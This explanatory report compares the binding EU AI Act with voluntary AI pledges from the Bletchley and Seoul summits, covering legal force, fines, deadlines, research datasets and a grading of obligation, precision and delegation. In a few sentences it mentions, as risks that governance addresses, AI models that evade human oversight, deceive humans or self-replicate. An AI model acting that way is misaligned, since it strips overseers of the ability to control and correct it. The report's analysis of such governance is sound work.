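# Comparing binding AI rules with voluntary AI pledges: legal force, compliance and enforcement capacity

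## The documents and the difference between binding and voluntary

Rules for artificial intelligence come in two broad forms, laws and public promises. Laws impose duties on the developers and users of AI and let public authorities punish breaches. In public promises, governments or companies announce what they intend to do without taking on a legal duty to do it. The leading example of a law is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024. Well-known promises came out of two international summits: the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, and the Seoul Declaration and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. At Seoul, many of the largest AI developers promised to test their most capable models, reduce severe risks and protect the models from theft. The AI Act obliges developers who sell such models in the EU to do much the same.

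### The declarations by governments

The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as "represented", including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Most of the text describes the benefits and dangers of AI, especially the dangers of "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time.

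The governments promise little that is specific. They "resolve" to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of safety research and keep up a global dialogue. They also plan to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in each country, while allowing that national approaches may differ. The promises are between governments. No company is a party, and the governments only encourage companies to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. The only forward-looking item with a date is the next meeting, in 2024. Anyone could check whether that meeting took place, but it is much harder to say what would count as failing to intensify cooperation.

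At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, a smaller group agreed the Seoul Declaration. The group consisted of the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the EU. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes (public bodies that research and test advanced AI) and "strive to promote" cooperation on safety research. An annex on safety science expresses a shared ambition to develop an international network. The leaders "welcome" that annex but only "note" the companies' commitments, which were announced the same day.

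Ministers from 27 countries and the EU followed on 22 May with a Ministerial Statement, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces alongside the leaders' texts. The statement is the most specific of the government documents. The ministers described models that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China does not appear on either of the Seoul lists.

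### The promise by companies

The declarations are statements by governments, while the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are promises by companies about their own conduct. The two are easy to confuse because they share the name Seoul. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI governance documents, sixteen organisations initially agreed to the commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more companies joined on 7 February 2025. The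 news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, which brings the total to twenty. Three of the twenty are Chinese, although China's government is absent from both Seoul government texts.

The central promise was to publish a safety framework by the time of the French summit, in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do at set thresholds. Eight numbered paragraphs describe the steps:

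- The company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models come to them.
- It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, and what procedure it will follow if a model reaches one.
- If no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

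The remaining paragraphs concern continued investment in these methods, internal responsibility, public reporting and the part that outsiders play in the assessments.

The companies kept considerable discretion. They set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that may include their home governments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. The text does not name anyone to whom the companies are accountable. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge, and a company's home government may receive details too sensitive to publish, but no body is responsible for checking performance and there is no penalty for failure. AGORA's editors label the document "not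 yet enacted", which suits a bill better than this pledge, because the pledge was complete once the companies agreed to it.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act is an EU regulation, a type of law that applies directly in every member state. The amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As written, the Seoul commitments apply earlier than the Act, since they cover decisions about training a model and whether to develop it.

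The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on credit, are lawful but carry extensive duties. The legal scholar Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that the third level, which involves transparency, covers systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, and systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text, whose output must be clearly marked. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level, minimal or no risk.

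Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, have their own duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risk it attributes to the most capable models. The European Commission explains that the Act sets a threshold for this category at 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) used in training, and that only a handful of companies develop such models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including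 by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

The maximum fine depends on the breach. The figures below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99*, the general penalty clause, and the European Commission's *Article 101*, which covers general-purpose models. In each row, the maximum for a large company is the higher of the two amounts.

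| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duties on high-risk systems, or transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €7 billion for a banned practice and €3 billion for a breach of the model duties. Under Article 99, small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000 for a banned practice. Article 101 contains no such reduction, but it requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

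The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed several of the dates through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates, and a comparison by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, gives the original ones.

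| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins for these, the bans, AI literacy and general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
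| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring or education (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. The European Parliament and Council said they amended the Act because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking AI systems. Without standards, companies found it harder than expected to work out how to comply.

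The postponement also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly could therefore avoid the high-risk duties altogether. The legislators also weakened the duty on AI literacy, though it is still binding. Companies must now take measures to support the development of their staff's knowledge of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that staff knew enough.

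### Binding force, compliance and effect

A *binding obligation*, or hard law, is a legal duty, whether or not anyone enforces it. A *voluntary commitment*, or soft law, is a public promise or recommendation that creates no legal duty. *Compliance* is conduct that matches the rule or promise. *Effectiveness* is how much the rule or promise changes conduct compared with what would have happened without it. *Enforcement capacity* is an authority's legal powers and the staff, money, expertise, information and political backing to use them.

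Two residential streets can illustrate how legal force, compliance, effectiveness and enforcement capacity differ. On the first, the town sets a speed limit of 30 km/h, which binds every driver even when no police are nearby. On the second, the residents sign a pledge to drive no faster than 30. If potholes already keep everyone there below 25, every resident complies with the pledge, but it is ineffective because it has not changed how anyone drives. The legal limit might lower the average speed on the first street from 50 to 35, which would make it effective even if most drivers still broke it. The town's enforcement capacity consists of its power to fine, a working speed camera, a clerk to process the photographs and a mayor who does not cancel the tickets.

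The same gaps appear in AI governance. A company that had already decided to publish a safety framework before it signed at Seoul could keep its promise in full, even though the promise had no effect on what it did. The high-risk rules of the AI Act, by contrast, can have an effect before there is any compliance to measure. Nobody has to comply with them until December 2027, but a company may well redesign a product now in anticipation.

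A document can also be partly binding and partly voluntary. An *instrument* is a complete governance document, such as a statute or a declaration, and a *provision* is a single clause that requires, forbids or recommends something. The AI Act is a binding instrument with voluntary elements. Providers of general-purpose models may follow a code of practice to show that they meet their duties, and those that do not must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance. The Commission also runs the AI Pact, through which companies can volunteer to meet key obligations of the Act. Under the Digital Omnibus, a company under investigation may offer commitments to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office can then make those commitments binding, and breaking them can lead to a fine.

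The practical question is which of two instruments with similar demands changes what developers do, and why. The Seoul commitments and Article 55 are close enough to compare, since both deal with risk assessment, adversarial testing and security. But in the Seoul commitments, companies also promised to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, to hold back models, neither of which Article 55 mentions. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which the Seoul text does not.

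An early episode gives limited support to the common view that law works and pledges do not. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) said that four major developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before release. It cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When the magazine asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A delay of some months on one promise is weak evidence against pledges in general, and the view also assumes that somebody will enforce the law.

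The dates support the opposing view that pledges move faster than binding rules. Companies that signed in May 2024 had about nine months to publish a framework, whereas the Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, with enforcement following a year later. These deadlines cannot show whether pledges achieve as much, because they don't reveal what a company would have done anyway. Speed is also less valuable if companies can revise a promise as easily as they made it. But the law, too, has been less fixed than it looks. The Commission proposed its package of amendments in November 2025, and less than eight months later the EU had signed the postponement of the high-risk duties into law.

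## Choosing which documents and clauses to compare

The AI Act and the Seoul commitments share some demands and differ on others, so a comparison's result depends partly on which parts an analyst chooses. The analyst has to decide whether to compare whole instruments or single provisions, which subject to hold constant, what date's versions to use, and whether to include drafts.

### Whole instruments or single provisions

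Comparing whole instruments is quick and suits broad questions about how a country regulates AI. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) sorts five documents by eleven features, including whether the document is law yet, whom it covers, who enforces it and what sanctions it allows. The five are the EU AI Act, China's interim measures on generative AI services, US Executive Order 14110, and bills from Canada and Brazil. The taxonomy excludes voluntary texts because, the paper argues, calling guidelines "regulation" gives the public a false sense of safety.

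However, a label for a whole document gives little information about its contents. The taxonomy rates the AI Act and the Canadian bill the same, "high" for preventive requirements and "medium" for remedies after harm, although the Canadian bill never became law (a separate entry records that it stalled). The executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mostly instructed federal agencies. It qualified because it placed one direct duty on industry, a reporting requirement for developers of very large models, yet it counts as much as the AI Act, as one document out of five.

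Other studies of whole documents examine their topics. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, analysed 13 documents from bodies such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO. A legal researcher labelled the concepts in six of them by hand, and software grouped related sentences in all 13. EU bodies issued 61 percent of the documents, and the AI Act is the only regulation among them. The study found that the vocabulary of the EU texts shifted over time from ethics to compliance and enforcement. This shift is hard to separate from the choice of documents, because four of the EU texts come from an expert group on trustworthy AI and the other four are the AI Act and related guidance.

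A project at MIT went further and scored the content of more than 1,000 documents from the AGORA collection, rating from 1 to 3 how extensively each covers topics such as 24 types of risk (*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, 2026). The top scores require clear and specific description, typically several sentences long, so a one-sentence ban could score lower than a page of advice. According to the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, most of the documents are American government proposals, and the language models used for scoring tended to overrate coverage where there was little.

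Comparing individual provisions takes much longer than comparing whole documents, but it shows who has to do what. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes 16 United Kingdom instruments in its dataset, of which two (12.5 percent) are binding. Counted by provision, the binding share is 12 out of 44, or 27 percent. None of those 12 provisions imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model, so the share is zero for an analyst interested in model developers.

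Provisions can also mislead when read alone, because definitions, exemptions and penalties often sit elsewhere in the same law. Someone who read only Article 55 of the AI Act would miss the fine in Article 101. It is safest to compare provisions while keeping each one linked to the rest of its instrument. Schwab and colleagues do this with a database that connects provisions to instruments and to the authorities responsible for them.

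### Subject, date and drafts

Holding the subject constant avoids comparing, say, a law on hiring software with a pledge about frontier models. A narrower subject makes the comparison fairer but leaves out more of AI governance. An analyst who looks only at duties to test general-purpose models would miss the AI Act's rules on copyright.

The texts also need a fixed date because they keep changing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which compares policy in eight jurisdictions, describes the position on 15 August 2026. But one date may not be enough. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a legal record needs to show both when a provision applied to the conduct in question and which version was in force when someone evaluated it. Suppose a company puts new hiring software on the EU market in September 2026. An analyst who checked the AI Act in June would have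 concluded that the high-risk duties would apply to the software. After the amendment took effect on 27 July, the same check would have shown they don't apply until December 2027.

Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset on 30 July 2026, three days after the amendment took effect. Their codebook gives each instrument one status, such as "in force" or "proposed", and has no separate category for a law that is in force but whose duties start later. That is good enough for a study of what governments have enacted, but an analyst who wants to know what companies must do today would have to record a starting date for every provision.

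Treaties raise a similar problem. Schwab and colleagues call the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI the only binding international treaty on the subject. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as non-binding as of March 2026, because none of its signatories had ratified it. The first description refers to the type of document and the second to its legal effect at the time, so anyone comparing documents has to decide which of the two to record.

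Drafts show where a country may be heading, and some countries have nothing else. Chile and Nigeria, for example, each have only one instrument in the dataset, a bill. But drafts change and are often abandoned. The Canadian bill is one example, and another is the draft AI policy that South Africa withdrew in April 2026. Schwab and colleagues include bills and code them as non-binding, which seems a reasonable compromise as long as readers know that the total includes them.

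### How Schwab and colleagues built their dataset

The study covers 19 national jurisdictions and the EU, which the team calls "AI middle powers", meaning places that host no developer of frontier models but still influence how such models are used and regulated. This definition excludes the United States and China. The team chose the sample for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read, and it warns against generalising from the results.

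An instrument qualified for the dataset if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass, such as generative AI, or if it contained a provision, in one of the study's four areas of governance, that responds to a risk specific to general-purpose AI. Loss of control over an AI system and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks. A law written in technology-neutral language qualified only if it targeted a harm such as voice cloning and explicitly extended to AI-generated material.

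The instrument also had to direct an identified actor to do something, although the team exempted national strategies and white papers from this test. The team then removed expired and withdrawn texts and sorted the rest by formal legal status, regardless of their practical effect. It excluded court judgments and anything on defence or national security.

These rules have some odd consequences. The Framework Convention is out, because it defines AI in general and mentions neither of the two risks that always qualify. A white paper from the United Arab Emirates is in, because it defines general-purpose AI, even though it contains no provision in any of the four areas. The areas themselves have their own tests:

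| Area | What a provision must do to count |
|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Require someone to assess serious risks to a sector or to society; assessing the effect on one person is not enough |
| Evaluation and verification | Direct someone to test a model or system, or to check claims about it, and state what they must examine |
| Prohibitions, monitoring and detection | Ban a use, capability or outcome, or provide for monitoring and detection; a ban counts even if it names no way of detecting breaches |
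| Serious incident reporting | Create a duty to notify someone of serious harm that has occurred; near misses do not count |

The researchers normally made one record for each section of an instrument and tagged it with every area the section addressed. They split a section if it placed duties on different actors or required tests at different times. Each record contains the exact wording, the actor responsible for the duty and the strength of the language. Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, helped find and code 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked every field against the source.

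Of the 587 records, 382 are positive provisions, meaning clauses the researchers found, and 205 are *confirmed absences*. The researchers recorded an absence only after completing a set search and finding nothing. If they could not complete the search, they marked the area "coverage uncertain". This distinguishes countries with no rule from countries nobody has examined, which most inventories of AI policy cannot do. For South Africa, for example, the researchers searched statutes, guidance and strategies, found no instrument that met the test, and had an expert check the result. An absence is still weaker evidence than a provision, since a better search could overturn it.

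Schwab and colleagues describe each of the 205 absences as a finding about one jurisdiction and one area, but 20 jurisdictions and four areas give only 80 combinations, or 92 with the three subnational units that the study lists separately. The total must include absences recorded at a finer level, probably instrument by instrument, so 205 is not the number of gaps in national law.

Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction, through interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and through comments on a report for the other 17. If an expert contradicted a code that the AI model had helped to assign, the team adopted the expert's view. These checks guard well against missing an important law but less well against inconsistent coding, because one researcher handled each jurisdiction and a second researcher was required only for records flagged as low-confidence. Some slips remain,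 such as a 2025 resolution by Brazil's National Council of Justice that the working paper counts as hard law in its text but labels soft law in its reference list. The team has published its lists of instruments, authorities and definitions but releases the provision records only on request, so outsiders cannot readily recalculate the main results.

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The provisions come from 101 instruments, of which 20 (about 20 percent) are binding. The overall binding share is thus almost the same whether provisions or instruments are counted, although the two shares differ sharply for a single country such as the United Kingdom.

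### How the selection shapes the result

The 22 percent binding share depends heavily on which non-binding provisions are counted. If the team had left out 100 of the 297 non-binding provisions, for instance by excluding strategies and bills, the binding share would have risen to 30 percent without any change in the law. The results also depend on which jurisdiction a rule is assigned to. Schwab and colleagues count ten jurisdictions without any binding provision, among them France and Germany, because they assign the AI Act only to the EU, even though the Act also binds a company in Berlin.

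Counting provisions also measures how densely a government has written about a subject, as Schwab and colleagues point out, and density is a poor guide to strength. The default is one record per section, so a statute that puts three strict duties in one section may yield a single record, while guidance that spreads one recommendation over five sections yields five. A country can therefore rank higher by publishing longer guidance.

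Criteria drawn from one of the documents being compared can favour that document. Schwab and colleagues based their definitions and thresholds on the AI Act, work by the OECD, and the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. They acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's strong showing. To reduce the bias, they set a lower threshold for systemic risk than the EU does and accepted definitions of narrower classes such as generative AI, but the EU still has an advantage.

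A comparison of the AI Act with the Seoul commitments will favor whichever text supplies the list of duties, because each contains duties that the other lacks. Researchers can test for this bias by scoring both texts twice, once against duties drawn from Article 55 of the Act and once against duties drawn from the commitments. A ranking that stays the same on both lists deserves more trust than one that changes with the list.

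A more basic limitation for comparing law with pledges is that Schwab and colleagues exclude voluntary industry commitments, on the ground that companies have no mandate to govern, and do not map non-binding international declarations. The dataset therefore includes the AI Act but not the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration or the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Its non-binding provisions come mostly from government guidance, strategies and bills, so the 22 percent figure indicates how often these governments chose law over their own non-binding tools but cannot show how laws compare with promises by companies.

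Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, made the opposite choice and included both the AI Act and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The study rates six governance arrangements on qualities such as legitimacy and accountability. Rost argues that omitting the commitments would bias the sample towards formal regulation, since they are the mechanism operating for the most capable systems. Because the commitments are the weakest arrangement in the sample, Rost examines the main pattern with and without them. Other comparisons that include a disputed case can easily do the same. Rost concedes that a poor rating for the commitments could come from their voluntary form or from the difficulty of overseeing very capable models, and this check does not separate the two.

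An analyst has to compare laws and pledges addressed to the same kind of party. The OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI are addressed to governments, as Golpayegani and colleagues note, whereas an EU regulation binds companies directly. Addressees can also vary among provisions on a single subject. In the data of Schwab and colleagues, 46 percent of the provisions on systemic risk assessment place the duty on a public authority. The Bletchley Declaration and Article 55 differ in both legal force and addressee, since the first is a promise by governments and the second is a law that binds companies. To isolate legal force, an analyst should compare Article 55 with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, since both concern what developers do. The Bletchley Declaration is better compared with a treaty between states, such as the Framework Convention.

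## Grading how binding a commitment is

Article 55 is law and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a promise, but that distinction is too coarse for a careful comparison. A treaty can be binding and yet so vague that nobody could prove a breach, while a voluntary code can be detailed and have a regulator behind it. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, divide legal force into three dimensions:

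- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds an actor, so that others can judge the actor's conduct under the rules and procedures of law.
- **Precision** is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
- **Delegation** is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and possibly make further rules.

The scheme was made for agreements between states, but its definitions also cover "other actors", so it extends to companies. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can be high while the others are low.

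### How to judge each dimension

The main test of obligation is whether the parties intended to bind themselves legally. Signature, ratification, registration with the United Nations and unconditional wording all suggest that they did. At the other extreme, the governments that agreed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, specified that it could not be registered as a treaty. Many texts lie in between. The climate convention of the 1990s is binding, but its parties act only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. The International Monetary Fund's founding agreement is also binding, but it requires members only to "endeavor" to adopt some economic policies.

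A precise rule leaves little room for reasonable disagreement about what it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, whereas the meaning of "do not drive recklessly" is clear only in a particular situation. With the least precise rules, nobody can determine whether conduct complies. Rules on loss of control over AI also vary in precision. Schwab and colleagues found that ethics texts from the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans, whereas an assessment framework in New South Wales refers to real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication. Checking whether a system has a kill switch is easier than checking whether it tends to deceive.

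A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed. A "drive slowly" sign would bring them down to 40, while a precise limit of 55 would not slow them down.

Delegation covers both settling disputes and making or applying rules. Disputes may be left to political bargaining or sent to a mediator, an arbitrator or, at the strongest end, a court whose decisions are binding. Arrangements for making or applying rules range from a forum for talks to a body that issues binding regulations and enforces them centrally.

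Delegation also changes the effect of vague wording. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have turned that phrase into a detailed body of law. Abbott and colleagues therefore treat vague rules with strong delegation as almost equal to the hardest kind of law. Without a court or regulator, the actors a rule covers usually interpret it themselves. The Seoul commitments ask companies to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and each company decides what is appropriate. Article 55 asks for "adequate" cybersecurity, which is no clearer, but the AI Office can disagree with a company about what is adequate.

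A common shorthand grades obligation (O), precision (P) and delegation (D), using a capital letter for high, a small letter for moderate and a dash for low. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is {O,P,D} because it is strong on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is {O,P,–} because it is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act is {–,p,–} because it is moderately precise but weak on obligation and delegation. A property marked with a dash may still be present to some degree.

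The grades leave out how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it. If a grade for legal force included compliance, nobody could use it to test whether legal force improves compliance.

### Why actors choose softer forms

Abbott and colleagues do not assume that harder law is better. Governments often accept vague or non-binding terms when they disagree about the norms or want to protect their autonomy, since they might otherwise reach no agreement. Soft terms are also useful when parties cannot foresee how a problem will develop and so may not want to commit to exact duties.

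A soft agreement can also be a first step toward a stricter one. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, with precise and elaborate rules. But agreements do not always become stricter. The rules on whaling kept roughly the same legal force over time, and international rules on exchange rates became softer when countries moved from fixed to floating rates.

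The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, which fits the argument from uncertainty. However, a company that just wanted few constraints would ask for the same clause, so the wording does not show a company's motive.

### Five AI texts graded

The table grades five AI texts on the three dimensions. Abbott and colleagues wrote long before these texts existed, so the grades are this report's judgements, and each cell gives the reason for its grade.

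| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Low: governments "resolve" to cooperate but take on no legal duty | Low: there is no test of whether cooperation has intensified | Low: no body interprets the text or checks performance |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Low: companies made a public promise, with no legal duty | Moderate: there are clear steps and a deadline, but companies set their own thresholds | Low: no outside body is responsible for checking |
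| Framework Convention on AI | High for its parties once in force; low until then | Low: parties have wide discretion over how to deal with private companies | Moderate once in force: parties report on what they do and need oversight bodies, but the treaty has no court of its own |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Moderate: signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they meet a legal duty | High: it lists systemic risks and sets staged deadlines for incident reports | Moderate: the AI Office supervises the legal duty behind the Code, but fines attach to the Act |
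| Article 55 of the AI Act | High: an EU regulation binds providers directly | Moderate: it names tasks such as adversarial testing but sets no pass mark | High: the AI Office can investigate and fine, and EU courts can interpret the article |

The Framework Convention needs two grades for obligation because it is a treaty that has not yet taken effect. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Two months before that, Golpayegani and colleagues had recorded no ratifications.

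The Council of Europe explains that five signatories must ratify the treaty, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so after its ratification at least four more are needed, including three from member states. Once these conditions are met, three months must pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

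Even then, the treaty will leave governments a lot of discretion. They must address the risks from private companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but can choose how. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, so ratification may add little to what companies in the EU already have to do. The treaty also excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

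The Council of Europe's text provides for a Conference of the Parties, a duty to report and oversight mechanisms. A grader could reasonably rate this delegation as low, because the conference consists of the governments that the treaty binds. Abbott and colleagues rated delegation as low in an earlier Council of Europe treaty of the same type, the Framework Convention on National Minorities, although in their table they used only "high" and "low" for most cases.

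### Why a single scale misorders the texts

In shorthand, the Bletchley Declaration is {–,–,–}, the Seoul commitments are {–,p,–}, the Convention in force would be {O,–,d}, the Code is {o,P,d} and Article 55 is {O,p,D}. The order of a single ranking from soft to hard depends on how much each dimension counts. The sums below give two points for a high grade, one for a moderate grade and none for a low one.

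| Method of ranking | Order, hardest first |
|---|---|
| Obligation first, then delegation, then precision | Article 55, Convention, Code, Seoul commitments, Bletchley |
| Sum of the grades, with the Convention in force | Article 55 (5), Code (4), Convention (3), Seoul commitments (1), Bletchley (0) |
| Sum of the grades, with the Convention as it stands | Article 55 (5), Code (4), Seoul commitments (1), Convention and Bletchley (0) |
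| Precision alone | Code, then Article 55 and the Seoul commitments, then the Convention and Bletchley |

The Convention ranks second in one ranking and ties for last in two others. Article 55 is the hardest text in three rankings, but it ranks below the voluntary Code on precision alone. Adding the scores also treats one step of precision as equal to one step of obligation, which nothing in the theory supports.

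Abbott and colleagues had the same problem with their table of treaties and other arrangements, which gives the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision. They warn that the order is only a rough indication. They think a binding but vague treaty, such as the 1985 ozone convention, may or may not be more legalised than a detailed but non-binding plan, such as Agenda 21 from the 1992 Rio environment conference.

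It is therefore better to publish all three grades and use whichever ones fit the question. Someone who wants to know whether a regulator could punish a developer needs the grades for obligation and delegation, while a developer's engineers, who have to decide which tests to run, will care more about precision.

### The in-between status of the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is the hardest of the five texts to classify. No company has to sign it, but its Safety and Security chapter is much more detailed than the law it helps to explain. The chapter's list of systemic risks includes major accidents, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

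Signatories may use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but that is weaker than the *presumption of conformity* that comes with following a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal duties it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to overcome that presumption. Following the Code is good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still find that the company has breached Article 55. Schwab and colleagues put this strongly, writing that the Code "cannot discharge a duty". They also report that no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet, so no provider can currently obtain the presumption.

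The Digital Omnibus made it harder for the Code to gain legal force. The original Act allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" within the EU by a formal decision. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Omnibus deleted that power on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect". Signatories can still rely on the Code as before.

The AI Office has a new power to make a company's own commitments binding, but it can use this power on only one company at a time and only after an investigation has begun. The power is therefore no substitute for general validity, which would have applied to the Code as a whole.

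The moderate grade for obligation is reasonable as long as the analyst states two facts beside it. The first is that the duty comes from Article 55 and would exist without the Code, so a strict lawyer would call the obligation low. The second is that a provider that does not follow the Code must prove its compliance some other way, so a company's compliance department might treat the obligation as high.

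### Wording and legal force

The strength of a clause's language is a separate matter from the force of the instrument that contains it. A bill may state that developers "must" test their models and still bind nobody, while a treaty in force may only ask governments to "endeavor" to do something. Schwab and colleagues recorded the two separately for the 382 provisions they found:

| Language of the provision | Number | Share |
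|---|---|---|
| Recommendation from a body without enforcement powers | 126 | 33% |
| Recommendation from a body with enforcement powers | 55 | 14% |
| Requirement, such as "must" | 94 | 25% |
| Standing mandate for an institution | 27 | 7% |
| Prohibition, such as "shall not" | 64 | 17% |
| Reporting duty | 9 | 2% |
| Permission | 7 | 2% |

Most of the 94 requirements are not in binding law. Requirements, prohibitions and reporting duties make up 167 provisions, but only 85 provisions of any kind are in binding law, so at least 82 of the 167 are in texts that create no legal duty. Some are in bills. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria have all drafted duties for providers to assess risks, but none has enacted them. Searching these documents for the word "must" would therefore lead to a large overestimate of how much of the text is law.

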